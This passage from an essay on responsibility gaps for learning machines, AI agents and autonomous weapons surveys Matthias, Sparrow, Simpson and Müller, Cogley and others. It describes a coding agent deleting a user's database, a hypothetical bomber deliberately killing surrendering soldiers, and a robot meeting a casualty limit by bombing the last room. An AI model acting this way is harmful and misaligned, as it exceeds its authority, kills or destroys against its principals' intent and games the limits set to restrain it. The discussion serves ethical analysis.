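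In 2004 the position was more cautious. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* set out to avoid the question of whether artificial agents have mental states, so its conclusion doesn't depend on the answer. If some AI system turned out to understand what it was doing, Floridi would have to give up "agency without intelligence" as a description of that system. The system would still meet the three criteria and so still be a moral agent in the minimal sense. But the reason for exempting it from blame would change, because Floridi and Sanders exempt machines for lacking the mental states that responsibility requires.

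## The learning lift: when the maker cannot predict the machine

If a machine can't deserve blame for the harm it causes, people will look for a human who can. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that when the machine learns, there may be no such human. His argument has four steps:

1. We can justly hold someone responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose between suitable alternatives.
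2. The operating manual of an ordinary machine passes control from the maker to the operator, by specifying what the machine will do. The operator is therefore responsible for the results when the machine works as specified, and the maker when it doesn't.
3. A machine that changes its own rules in use can behave in ways that neither the maker nor the operator could have predicted or prevented.
4. So neither of them is justly responsible for that behaviour, and nobody else is either.

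The second step applies even to things that come without a manual. We hold someone responsible if they use a candle properly and burn down the house, but we hold the manufacturer responsible if the candle explodes, because candles aren't supposed to explode.

Matthias accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a Mars vehicle by radio, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole during a sandstorm. He treats this as an ordinary accident for which nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. He seems to think accidents with learning machines are different because there will be so many of them. We depend more and more on such machines and are unlikely to give them up, and he thinks that leaving so much harm without anyone responsible would threaten both our moral framework and the legal idea of liability. Robert Sparrow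 later used a similar argument against autonomous weapons.

### Half an hour on the 34th floor

Learning lifts were already in regular use in 2004. Matthias describes a tower with ninety floors and sixteen lifts, where a week-long conference takes place on the 34th floor. The software should learn to leave idle lifts waiting there, and should learn something else when the conference ends. He asks who would be responsible if such a lift left an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he missed a meeting and someone lost a lot of money.

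The maker can say that the lift had changed its own parameters to suit the building's traffic, so nobody at the factory could have predicted what it would do that day. The maker may even be able to prove mathematically that the software will eventually minimize overall waiting time, but that doesn't help the executive, who was waiting before the software had reached that point.

Matthias thinks the way the lift learns makes errors of this kind unavoidable. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions and adjusts itself according to the results. It can test a different parking floor only by sending a lift there, and sometimes the new floor will turn out to be worse. Traffic keeps changing, so the trials never end, and the designer has to permit errors for the system to keep adapting. Engineers can test a neural network, but they can't read what it has learned and remove a mistake,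 as a programmer can with ordinary code. If the system goes on learning after the tests, it may no longer behave as it did in them.

But "error" here covers any choice that turns out worse than another, including one that makes somebody wait twenty seconds longer, so half-hour waits may still be avoidable. The maker could add a fixed rule that sends the nearest lift to any call unanswered for five minutes, and let the software learn within that limit. The maker also chose the software's goal. Software that minimises total waiting time will leave one person waiting for half an hour if this saves more than three seconds for each of 600 others. Even a perfectly trained lift could therefore strand the executive because of the goal its designers gave it.

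One of Matthias's three other examples is a Mars vehicle that steers itself. It stores images of the ground it has crossed, with an estimate of how difficult each stretch was, and uses them to choose a route. If it drives into a hole, the operator did not command it to, and the programmer can say that the software was sound and relied on facts it gathered only after landing. Another example is an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, which learns that galloping saves battery power, gallops round a flat and injures a small child.

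The remaining example, a program that looks for cancer cells in biopsy images, doesn't obviously belong with the others. It is meant for places without an experienced pathologist, and its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, which also made false alarms more common. Matthias thinks we can't justly blame the programmer for a false alarm if everyone knew the program's limits beforehand. That is probably right, but the reason is that the programmer made a sensible trade-off between two risks he understood, not that the machine escaped his control.

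Matthias's argument doesn't require the machine to be a moral agent, even in Floridi and Sanders's minimal sense. He says that whether machines are really intelligent is irrelevant, because the gap concerns the humans. The machines don't need goals in any rich sense either. The lift adjusts its behaviour to shorten waits, but it needn't want anything, and the cancer program only sorts images. MENACE, the matchbox machine, would also serve as an example if somebody had bet a lot of money on its next move. Pointing out that machines lack minds therefore doesn't answer Matthias. He can agree, and his conclusion then becomes harder to avoid, because nobody can blame the machine instead.

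### Ten strandings a year

Suppose a lift system makes a million trips a year and strands someone once in every 100,000 trips. The maker can expect about ten strandings a year. If the strandings are independent of one another, the chance of a year without any is about 1 in 22,000. The maker therefore knows almost for certain that the lift will strand some people, without knowing whom or when.

Matthias considers this reply in a footnote. He says that a statistic, such as 97% of lifts performing within 1% of their best, doesn't guarantee against errors and so doesn't help with the question of responsibility. He is right that it guarantees nothing, but we often blame people for running a risk even when they couldn't have said exactly when the harm would come. We would blame a bus company that skips its brake checks, for example, even though it doesn't know which bus will crash.

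The statistic does change what the maker might be to blame for. The maker had no control over the executive's trip, but did control whether to sell a lift with that failure rate. Whether selling it was wrong depends on facts the example omits. If the five-minute rule would cut the strandings from ten a year to one while adding only a second to the average wait, leaving it out was careless. If the best conventional lifts strand thirty people a year, nobody knows how to get below ten, and the maker told the building's owner all this, it is hard to see what the maker did wrong.

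Matthias partly concedes the point. In another footnote he says the maker might be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual didn't properly warn of the dangers. He calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safe alternative. But it is probably the main point if we want to know whether anyone deserves blame in connection with the stranding, though it is a different one if we are asking only about one stranding.

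His argument is stronger when the maker can't estimate the rate. The figure of 1 in 100,000 would have to come from other buildings, or from the same building in an earlier year, and a system that keeps learning may behave differently in this building now. The argument is stronger still when nobody anticipated the kind of harm that occurs. The robot dog's gallop may have surprised its designers, but it isn't hard to foresee that a heavy toy running around a flat might knock over a child.

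*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, disputes the control premise with a different case. A driver with epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver had no control over the car at that moment, but knew about the risk, weighed it and chose to drive. The chapter concludes that someone can be responsible without having control, and that the same applies to a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon or a person who uses a self-driving car.

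That conclusion seems too strong, because the driver did control whether to drive. The case shows that control can come earlier, when someone decides to take the risk. If earlier control counts, Matthias's first premise is plausible, but it doesn't support his conclusion about the lift, because the maker had that control too. If only control over the particular event counts, his conclusion follows, but the driver would not be responsible either. The chapter allows that there may still be a gap when nobody could have foreseen the consequences, and this argument leaves Matthias with roughly the same gap.

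### Duties that don't depend on control

Some critics reject the control premise altogether. *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (Johnson, 2014) describes two such replies, both from 2008. Santoro and colleagues point out that society already has ways of assigning responsibility without control, such as strict liability. Nagenborg and colleagues argue that engineers are responsible for the machines they create even if they can't control them, because that responsibility comes with being an engineer.

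Strict liability would get the executive compensated. It also counts against part of Matthias's claim, since he mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together and thinks the gap affects both. But someone can have a duty to pay without deserving blame, like a careful owner whose dog bites a stranger. Appealing to professional duty is more promising, because engineers who neglect their duties do deserve blame. It leaves open the case of an engineer who did everything the profession requires and whose machine caused harm anyway.

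Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, replies that people can be answerable for a harm without being at fault. He starts from Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous of the driver to call this bad luck and say that it had nothing to do with him. The parents can demand an explanation, and he owes them one, even if all he can say is that he did his best and the accident was beyond his control. On Kiener's view, people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. If an autonomous lorry hits someone, its programmers, testers and users may all have to answer for it, so he speaks of an "abundance" of responsibility rather than a gap.

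Other philosophers, including David Shoemaker, deny that the lorry driver is answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect the driver's judgement. Still, the driver seems to owe the parents something. The lift's maker likewise owes the executive a fuller explanation than that the lift taught itself. The maker could say what the software was minimising, how engineers tested it and why they set no limit on waiting times. But this is compatible with Matthias's argument if the responsibility gap is a gap in blame, since Kiener agrees that an answerable person can escape blame by showing that they took due care.

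Johnson argues that people may choose to use machines nobody can understand or control, but that accepting that nobody is responsible for them is a further choice, which the technology does not force. Responsibility depends on what people expect of one another, and those expectations are negotiable. The technology is negotiable too, because funders, regulators, manufacturers and the public all influence what engineers build. Johnson mentions a 2012 report for the US Department of Defense that put less weight on making robots autonomous and more on having them support human decisions. She wants to keep humans responsible because this pressures developers to make their products safe, and she worries that talk of an inevitable responsibility gap will make people comfortable with one.

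Matthias could reply that he was asking what would be just. A society can decide to blame lift makers for every stranding, but that wouldn't make the blame fair. Johnson's argument works better against the claim that makers have lost control. If engineers could have designed a controllable lift and chose not to, they can hardly excuse themselves by saying they couldn't control the one they built. Matthias thinks there is often no such choice, because simpler machines can't do the work. That may be true of exploring planets, but simpler lifts served tall buildings for a long time.

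### Whether the gap exists, and whether it matters

Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He regards moral responsibility as a flexible process that can take in new technologies. *Find the Gap* quotes him as saying that we often hold people to account because "we want to see that the future is better than the past", not necessarily because they deserve to suffer. *Find the Gap* proposes that we worry less about blame for past harms and more about making the people behind these systems act responsibly.

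The lift's maker can learn from the stranding, and the executive may care more about that than about seeing anyone suffer. But the maker's ability to learn, like Schlick's forward-looking theory, gives us a reason to influence the maker without settling whether the maker deserves blame.

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks when such gaps are supposed to occur, without ruling them out. He imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle whose behaviour she can't predict. She has made no effort to find or reduce the risks, and the vehicle injures bystanders. She is to blame for her carelessness, however autonomous the vehicle is. Anyone who knowingly runs a high risk or means to cause harm is also to blame. A gap can therefore arise only if everyone involved took due care. Königs thinks that believers in the gap haven't identified any conduct that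 would be blameworthy with an ordinary machine but becomes blameless because the machine is autonomous.

This weakens the most common worry about gaps, that makers will stop being careful if nobody can justly blame them. If gaps arise only when makers have been careful, careless makers still face blame. Königs also suggests it may be fair to make people pay for damage they caused even when they don't deserve blame.

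His argument depends heavily on "due care", and it isn't clear what that requires of someone who builds a learning machine. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) make this objection to a similar view held by Simpson and Müller, who compare AI accidents to the occasional collapse of a bridge for which nobody is to blame. People broadly agree on what counts as reasonable care for bridges, but they are still arguing about it for AI. And if engineers alone set the standard, they may honestly conclude that nobody is to blame for an accident because everyone did what engineers normally do. Courts in medical negligence cases have tended to stop relying only on doctors' opinions for this sort of reason. The objection means that we often can't tell whether a maker was careful until someone other than the maker has set a standard, though it doesn't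 show that careful makers deserve blame.

Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, replies to Königs that a responsibility gap that leaves everybody unmoved makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers no one. This is mostly a disagreement about definitions. Königs says there is a gap whenever nobody is responsible for what a system does because the system is autonomous. If a gap also requires that somebody ought to be responsible, then gaps are problems by definition, and Königs himself says his claim would then be that there are no gaps.

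### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that both sides have treated several problems as one. They distinguish four kinds of responsibility, and a different gap can arise in each. In naming these gaps, they use "accountability" in its ordinary sense of having to explain oneself, not in Floridi's sense.

| Gap | What goes wrong | How far the replies close it |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Nobody deserves blame for a harm | They close it when someone was careless or took an unreasonable risk. Strict liability compensates the victim but doesn't establish blame. |
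| Moral accountability | People can't explain their part in an outcome to one another | Kiener says who owes an explanation, but this doesn't make the machine easier to explain. |
| Public accountability | A public body can't explain its decisions to citizens | Johnson's argument implies that a society can insist on explanations, but not that it will. |
| Active responsibility | Designers, managers or users don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or can't or won't fulfil it | Nagenborg and colleagues' professional duty covers engineers but not managers or users. |

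Matthias was writing about culpability, which is also where the replies are most successful. The other gaps can arise without a machine that learns. Some US states used private contractors' software to allocate welfare benefits, and when it went wrong the contractors couldn't or wouldn't say why. A manager may sincerely believe that her company's product benefits the public and that reducing its harmful effects isn't her job. Strict liability might make her company pay for some of the harm, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci doubt that it would be enough, because a rich company can treat compensation as a cost of doing business and much risky behaviour never causes provable harm.

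Their own remedy is "meaningful human control", which has two conditions. The whole arrangement of people and machines must respond to the relevant human reasons. And for each relevant action of the system, at least one person must understand what the system can and can't do, and know that others may hold them responsible for it. In the tower, a telephone on each floor and a caretaker who can send a lift by hand would help meet both conditions, without anyone needing to predict what the software will do next.

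### Agents that vary without learning

A language model's weights, the numbers set in training, normally stay fixed while people use it, so an agent built on the model doesn't rewrite its own rules as the lift does. Its behaviour still varies. The model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. The agent's behaviour also depends on everything it has read so far, including the user's files and the output of other programs.

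Suppose that in a certain situation a coding agent archives old files 98% of the time and deletes them 2% of the time. Its developer can expect about 20 deletions in 1,000 such situations but can't predict which situations will lead to them. The lift raised the same problem, and the same reply applies. The reply is a little stronger here because the model's weights are fixed, so the developer can test it in the same situation many times before selling it, and customers will use the same model that was tested.

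The variation doesn't give us a reason to blame the agent instead. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that random sampling isn't choice or authorship, because reasons don't guide the model's outputs and the model doesn't own them as commitments. Whether or not he is right about reasons, randomness doesn't make an output a choice, just as it doesn't make a roulette wheel's result one.

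The range of things these agents do makes a better case for a gap. According to *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2025), the maker of a medical diagnostic tool can foresee how it might cause harm much more easily than the maker of a general-purpose system can. A lift company could list most of the ways a lift goes wrong. The developer of an agent that writes code, sends email and buys things would need a much longer list and would probably miss some. Even so, developers can foresee many of the kinds of harm. Anthropic couldn't have known that Claude Code would delete Grigorev's database that evening, but anyone could foresee that an agent able to delete things would sometimes delete the wrong ones. Matthias also argued that no human could supervise sixteen lifts in real time, but a coding agent can stop and ask before it deletes anything, if its user is willing to wait.

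Recent work also emphasises how many people are involved. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies Matthias's argument to AI agents, arguing that none of the users, developers, deployers or third parties has complete control over what an agent does. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) makes much the same argument about chatbots that people turn to for advice, and adds that each party can point to the system's complexity to reduce its own share of responsibility. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) asks who is at fault when an agent carries out a harmful request from someone who isn't its owner. The candidates include the person who asked, the developers who gave the agent unrestricted access to a computer, and the company that trained the model.

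But responsibility doesn't require complete control. We blame bad drivers even though they don't have complete control over what happens on the road. And people may still deserve blame when it is hard to blame one person. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, a crew member had left the doors open, someone else hadn't checked them, and the designers had built a ship without proper safeguards. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* points out that several people were responsible, and the difficulty was working out who was responsible for what. Most of the cases in this recent work look more like the ferry disaster than the gap Matthias described.

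*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes two harder cases, one in which an agent's owner hides behind anonymous shell companies and one in which the owner dies while the agent keeps running. A hidden owner may well deserve blame but be hard to find. If the owner is dead, there may be nobody left who controls the agent or has any duty to watch it. Whoever operates the computers it runs on could presumably still switch it off, unless it runs on a decentralised network that nobody controls.

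## The autonomous bomber: whom to try for a robot's war crime

For practical reasons, it is hard to hold an owner responsible who has died or gone into hiding. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) described a case where everyone involved is alive and known, and argued that we still couldn't justly blame any of them.

An AI system is flying a military aircraft. It finds a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly signalled that they want to surrender, and it bombs them. Sparrow stipulates that this was no mistake. The system had identified its target correctly, its orders were clear and it knew what the bombs would do. It also had reasons. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or perhaps it wanted to frighten other soldiers, test its weapons or avenge robots that the enemy had destroyed. A human pilot who did this would face a charge of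 war crimes. Sparrow asks whom we should try instead, and argues as follows:

1. An army fights justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. When an autonomous weapon decides to kill, we can't justly hold its programmers, its commander or the weapon itself responsible.
3. So it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow supports the first premise by arguing that killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives have a right to know who decided on the killing and why. He also argues that if courts can't identify who is responsible for war crimes, they can't prosecute anyone, so armies will probably behave worse. He accepts that every war includes some deaths for which nobody is to blame, so he objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible. He thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel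 mines.

An obvious remedy is to require a human to approve every attack. The manager of a US Army robotics programme assured Sparrow that this would happen. Sparrow doubts that the requirement would last, because air combat may become too fast for human decisions and enemies will attack the radio links. Once one country's weapons can fight without human approval, other countries will also have a strong incentive to drop the requirement.

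### Three suspects

We can blame the programmers if they were careless. But if they warned the army that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, Sparrow thinks responsibility passes to whoever sends it into battle. If the weapon learns from experience, its choices may depend as much on that experience as on its programming, which is Matthias's argument from unpredictability. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

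The commander looks like a better candidate. When artillery shells land off target, we hold the officer responsible because the officer accepted that risk when deciding to fire. Sparrow thinks the same reasoning applies to existing weapons that guide themselves to a target, but he thinks weapons that choose their own targets are different. The officer's orders influence such a weapon's choices without determining them, and the more autonomous the weapon is, the less fair it is to punish the officer for what it does.

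That leaves the machine. Sparrow argues that we can hold an agent responsible only if we could punish it, and that punishment has to make the offender suffer. We could stop a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but it is hard to imagine a robot suffering in a way that would matter to us. If we punished a robot that could suffer in that way and then found it innocent, we would feel that we had seriously wronged it. Such a robot would have the moral status of a person, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a human soldier.

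On Sparrow's view, the bomber is independent enough that the humans around it aren't to blame for what it does, but nobody can punish the bomber either. He considers holding the commander responsible anyway, but thinks this may punish officers for things they couldn't control. He concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they might kill or to the officer held responsible.

### Two meanings of "autonomous"

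The argument depends heavily on Sparrow's claim that "autonomy and moral responsibility go hand in hand". He calls an agent autonomous when its actions originate in it and reflect its own ends. A fully autonomous agent has also, in some sense, chosen those ends. He says that if an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does.

Read literally, Sparrow's claim that autonomy and responsibility go together doesn't produce a responsibility gap. If the bomber is autonomous, it is responsible for the bombing. If it can't be responsible, it isn't autonomous, so its autonomy can't excuse anyone. To get a gap, Sparrow needs a weapon with enough autonomy to excuse the humans but too little to be responsible itself.

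He can get this only by using "autonomous" for two different capacities. A weapon has goal-directed autonomy if it can select targets and adjust its attack without instructions for each step. It would have responsible autonomy if it could also recognise moral reasons and decide for itself which ends were worth pursuing. The bomber has goal-directed autonomy. But we usually excuse other people for what an adult does because the adult could have seen that it was wrong and refrained, which takes responsible autonomy.

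The two are easy to confuse. Jain, quoted in IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, defines a robot as strongly autonomous if it can act "for reasons that are internal to it and in light of its own experience". This describes something like human autonomy, but Matthias's learning lift nearly meets the definition if a stored target for waiting times counts as a reason.

In *The Soldier's Share*, Schieman borrows a similar distinction from Heather Roff, between autonomy as the power to give oneself laws and autonomy as a delegated power to carry out a task. He argues that people who delegate a task to a machine with only the second kind keep the moral responsibility.

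The bomber's reasons support this. In a footnote, Sparrow explains that talk of revenge or frightening the enemy is how an observer would interpret the machine, which may really be weighing battlefield factors it was programmed to consider. He suggests that its objectives might include preserving friendly forces, attacking enemy morale and gathering information about new weapons. These objectives closely match the supposed reasons for the bombing. If people wrote them and left out any rule against killing soldiers who surrender, they made a terrible mistake, and the machine's autonomy doesn't excuse it.

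Sparrow could reply that a future weapon might revise its own values and abandon a rule about prisoners that its engineers had carefully built in. The engineers might then be blameless, but this would be because they took care and couldn't have foreseen the change. They would be just as blameless if an unforeseeable fault had sent an ordinary missile off course.

In another note, Sparrow admits that he has oversimplified, since people can share responsibility for what an autonomous agent does by helping it or by creating the circumstances in which it acts. He still thinks that we can't attribute responsibility for an autonomous agent's actions to others, because the agent is their author. But we often hold others responsible for what a human agent does. Schieman discusses Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl and killed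 her parents and sister. The army had waived a criminal record that should have kept him out. Before the murders he had told a psychiatrist, a chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill Iraqis. Schieman blames Green fully, and also blames the officers who kept him on duty with a gun.

Similarly, under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, commanders can be responsible for a subordinate's war crime if they knew about it, or had information that should have told them, and didn't do everything feasible to prevent or repress it. If a human subordinate's guilt doesn't automatically excuse the commander, it is hard to see why a machine's lack of guilt should. Ignorance may be a good excuse for a commander who had no warning, whether the subordinate was a human or a machine.

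### Parents and child soldiers

The comparison with parents has a related weakness. We stop holding parents responsible for their children mainly because the children become responsible themselves. A weapon leaving the factory has not become responsible. It is more like a ten-year-old sent out with a loaded gun by his parents, who would still be responsible for what he did.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child soldier decides whether to shoot, so the adults don't fully control what happens. But the child is too young to understand the full moral significance of killing, and so isn't responsible for it. Sparrow concludes that when child soldiers kill civilians, nobody is responsible.

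Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reply that somebody is clearly responsible. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central and east Africa, and Simpson and Müller hold Kony and his adult lieutenants responsible for the killings that followed. They think Kony's desire for unjust killings is only part of the reason. Driving is an acceptable activity, but it is negligent to let a learner drive alone, even one who is almost competent.

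Simpson and Müller accept that there are responsibility gaps of the kind Sparrow describes. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys abducted and killed James Bulger, a British toddler. If the boys' parents couldn't reasonably have foreseen this, nobody was fully responsible for his death. But an army deliberately arms its robots and sends them out to fight, which the parents hadn't done with their sons.

This reply seriously damages Sparrow's argument, because child soldiers were his best evidence for the in-between category. Their example shows that someone can make decisions without being responsible for them, but not that those decisions excuse the adults who armed them.

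Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, argues that a weapon either is an agent in the morally relevant sense or isn't, with no category in between. If it isn't, responsibility falls on the people who knew or should have known what harm they were contributing to, unless the death was a genuine accident. If it is, the weapon is responsible in proportion to its autonomy, and we may wrong it by reprogramming it or sending it to war.

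Robillard thinks the weapon probably makes no decisions of its own. Its software carries out a procedure that people designed, and he thinks it makes no moral difference whether a computer or an office full of workers carries it out. In the abstract of *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017), he calls it incoherent to suppose that a weapon makes genuine decisions without being responsible for them. Child soldiers are a problem for that claim, since they seem to do this. But Robillard can reject Sparrow's conclusion without the claim. He could allow that the bomber makes decisions, as a child does, and still hold the people who deployed it responsible.

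### How many wrongful deaths are tolerable?

Simpson and Müller also argue that some wrongful killings by robots would be nobody's fault, and that this needn't make it wrong to use the robots. They compare these killings to the collapse of a bridge in a flood so rare that building for it would have wasted money. Public authorities would set a "tolerance level", the reliability a weapon must achieve in attacking only legitimate targets. Engineers would have to build weapons to that level, and commanders would have to use them only in the conditions for which it was set. If everyone did so, a weapon might still attack, say, one non-combatant for every hundred combatants, and nobody would be to blame for those deaths.

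They require that the weapon put non-combatants at less risk than an all-human army would, and that this risk be as low as is technologically feasible.

Even so, the arrangement may seem unfair. An army that sends robots protects its own soldiers, while civilians on the other side, who never agreed to this, bear the risk of malfunctions. Simpson and Müller reply with an example that they adapt from the philosopher James Lenman. Twenty million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying from some danger, and a government can reduce it in different ways:

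| Policy | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as before, for the sake of everyone else. Policy G is also unequal, but it reduces everyone's risk. Simpson and Müller think using robots that meet their two conditions would be like G, because one side's soldiers would face no risk and the other side's civilians would face less risk than they would from human soldiers.

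This works if the same operations would take place either way. But a government that isn't risking its own soldiers may be more willing to fight. If robots halve the risk to civilians in each operation but the government orders three times as many, the total risk goes up by half. Simpson and Müller call this worry serious, and they don't claim to have shown that using such weapons would be right all things considered.

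Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, objects that their approach only suits simpler weapons than the one Sparrow imagines. Suppose an army trains its soldiers so well that they meet both conditions, but one of them commits a war crime anyway. We still want to know whether that soldier deserves blame, and we can't learn that from the low crime rate. Cogley is right about the soldier because the soldier is a responsible agent, but we don't yet know whether the bomber is one. If it isn't, then bombing people who had surrendered was a weapon failure, however intelligently the weapon reasoned, and the failure rate is relevant to whether its commander should have used it.

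Simpson and Müller's scheme would also give the relatives part of the answer that Sparrow thinks they deserve. They could find out who set the tolerance level and why, and whether the commander kept to the rules. Sparrow might object that someone has to take responsibility for this particular death, not just for a failure rate. But no gunner decides which person a stray shell will kill, and Sparrow is satisfied if the officer takes responsibility for the decision to fire. It isn't clear why the decision to send the bomber should be different.

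Simpson and Müller summarise their position as "Regulate; don't ban", but governments haven't agreed on a treaty that would do either. In November 2026, a UN weapons conference in Geneva failed to start negotiations on binding rules (Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026), although Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Experts will keep drafting a text until 2028 (日本時事新聞, *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず*, 2026), and states haven't decided whether it will be binding.

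### Accepting the blame in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept most of Sparrow's argument but think he missed the possibility that a general or president could agree beforehand to take the blame and punishment for whatever the weapons do. They call this "blank check" responsibility and suggest making it a condition of holding office.

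Sparrow objected that it is unfair to punish officers for decisions they didn't control, but an officer who knew the risks and freely accepted them has little reason to object. Champagne and Tonkens compare the officer to a ship's captain, who accepts blame for subordinates' conduct as part of the job. They admit that their proposal resembles scapegoating, but think consent makes it fair. If nobody is willing to accept the blame, nobody should deploy the weapons. They suggest asking serving officers whether they would accept it.

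This would give commanders a strong reason to be careful, but it doesn't settle who deserves blame. Suppose two generals sign the same undertaking. One tests the bomber for years and has excellent evidence that it spares soldiers who surrender. The other sends it out after a week, against the engineers' advice. If both bombers then attack a surrendering column, both generals must accept what they agreed to, but only the careless one has done something seriously wrong.

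Champagne and Tonkens expect critics to say that nobody can be morally responsible for an act without some causal link to it, and they reply that we don't have to accept this. Their reply works for debts, because someone who guarantees a loan can owe money that another person spent. But guilt doesn't seem to transfer this way, since a mother who offers to go to prison in place of her son doesn't become guilty of his crime.

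The proposal may still satisfy Sparrow's first premise. On his account, an army shows its enemies enough respect if somebody accepts responsibility for killing them or could justly be held responsible. A general who signs in advance has accepted responsibility, even if the general does not deserve blame.

### Punishing the machine

Cogley defends blaming the robot itself, the option that Sparrow found hardest to take seriously. Any robot that has to tell soldiers from civilians will sometimes make mistakes, so its designers will want it to learn from criticism. Cogley imagines giving it "machine guilt", an internal state that records that it did wrong, and how badly, and causes it to revise its judgements about what to do. This state needn't be painful. People blame a wrongdoer partly to mark the act as wrong and partly to get the wrongdoer to acknowledge it. A robot with machine guilt could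 acknowledge a wrong and change its behaviour, so Cogley thinks it would deserve blame.

He concedes that we may not be able to punish something we can't harm, so he writes "punishment*" for disabling or destroying a robot in a way that expresses condemnation. If we punish soldiers to educate them, deter others or restore trust, he thinks punishing* robots could serve the same purposes. If the only thing missing is the pleasure of hurting the offender, he thinks we should question our desire for it.

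*Punishing Robots* reaches a similar conclusion by considering four purposes of punishment separately. We can incapacitate a robot by switching it off, rehabilitate it by retraining it, and deter it by giving it orders that make its success depend on restraint. Only retribution requires suffering, and the paper argues that retribution's value can't outweigh the lives such weapons might save.

The paper's example of deterrence is an order to clear a house of armed opponents without killing more than three unarmed people. The robot has a reason to avoid each such death, because a fourth would mean failure. But the paper also points out a flaw. If there are four rooms with three civilians in each, and the robot clears three rooms without killing any civilians, it can throw grenades into the last room and still succeed. A soldier who understood why the limit was there wouldn't do this. The robot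 is only following a limit that someone set, and the paper itself says that the humans who draft the rules of engagement would be to blame for disproportionate attacks.

Cogley's robot is more sophisticated, since it distinguishes moral wrongs from other errors. But it would learn the distinction from examples that people had scored, and revising its judgements to match their scores may not amount to understanding why killing prisoners is wrong. Sparrow would add that the robot can't suffer, although whether responsibility requires the capacity to suffer is a separate question. Even if Cogley is right, he agrees that blaming the robot wouldn't excuse programmers and commanders who acted wrongly.

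Champagne and Tonkens also point out that reprogramming may prevent the next atrocity but leaves the first one unpunished, which counts against treating it as punishment. Whether this matters depends on whether retribution is worth having.

### Compensation and the wish for punishment

*Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (Danaher, 2016) argues that having someone to blame matters at least to the people who were harmed. Compensation is the easier problem, because strict liability or a public insurance fund can compensate them even if nobody was at fault. But people also want to see a culpable wrongdoer punished, and many philosophers think they are right to want this. Danaher thinks such punishment is appropriate only for someone who intended the harm, or was reckless or grossly negligent about it. A careful manufacturer wouldn't meet this standard, and he doubts that a robot could. People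 will then look for someone to punish and find nobody who deserves it, which he calls a "retribution gap".

Danaher writes about civilian robots, but his argument fits the bomber well. The state could pay the dead soldiers' families generously, and they might still want a trial. Danaher worries that people in their position will settle for a scapegoat. His example is Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whom the Allies executed for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly didn't know about the crimes.

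Danaher admits that a strict believer in retribution needn't see a gap here, because if nobody deserves punishment, nobody has escaped it. He worries about what people will do when they want to punish someone anyway. Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, reports that after a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people in a city near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres.

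Kraaijeveld thinks that people should learn to control this desire when nobody is to blame, as they should an unwanted bias. He relies on an evolutionary argument that anger leads us to punish because punishing had useful effects, such as deterrence. If so, our anger is poor evidence that punishment is good in itself. The argument doesn't show that retribution is wrong, because there may be other reasons for it. It also doesn't apply if someone is to blame. Before telling the soldiers' families to control their anger, we need to know who set the bomber's objectives, who tested it and whether they knew that it might kill people who surrendered. Sparrow doesn't tell us, so we can't yet say that nobody deserves the families' anger.

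## Volkswagen's emissions software: engineers, company and code

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a real case, unlike Sparrow's imaginary bomber. For years, the company used software in these cars to cheat on emissions tests, and prosecutors and courts have investigated who was responsible.

The US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (2017) summarises the charges and the statement of facts that prosecutors filed with the court. According to this summary, Volkswagen's engineers were designing a diesel engine in 2006 for the American market, where limits on nitrogen oxides, a family of air pollutants, were about to become stricter. The people running the project realised that they couldn't meet the limits with an engine that enough customers would want, and decided to cheat.

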